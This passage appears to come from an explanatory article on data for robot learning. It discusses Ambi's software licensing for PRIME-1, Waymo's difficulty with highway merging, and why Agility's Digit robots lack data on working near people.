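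Ambi now also licenses its software for other makers' warehouse robots, which SiliconANGLE (2026) expects to bring in more data for PRIME-1. Recordings from different machines and sites could be more useful than the same number of hours from Ambi's own sorters, even if none come from a home.

Even a closely related skill can be difficult. Goldberg's example of such a skill for Waymo was merging onto highways, and Waymo has since had to withdraw from freeways.

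Digit's archive also lacks data on how people reach past the robot, step into its path or hand it things. More hours in the same enclosures won't add that data, because the enclosures keep people away. Amazon tested two Digits in 2023, and they could do the job, but the need to separate them from workers hindered a wider rollout. Agility is designing its next model to work closer to people, which would let it collect this data for the first time.
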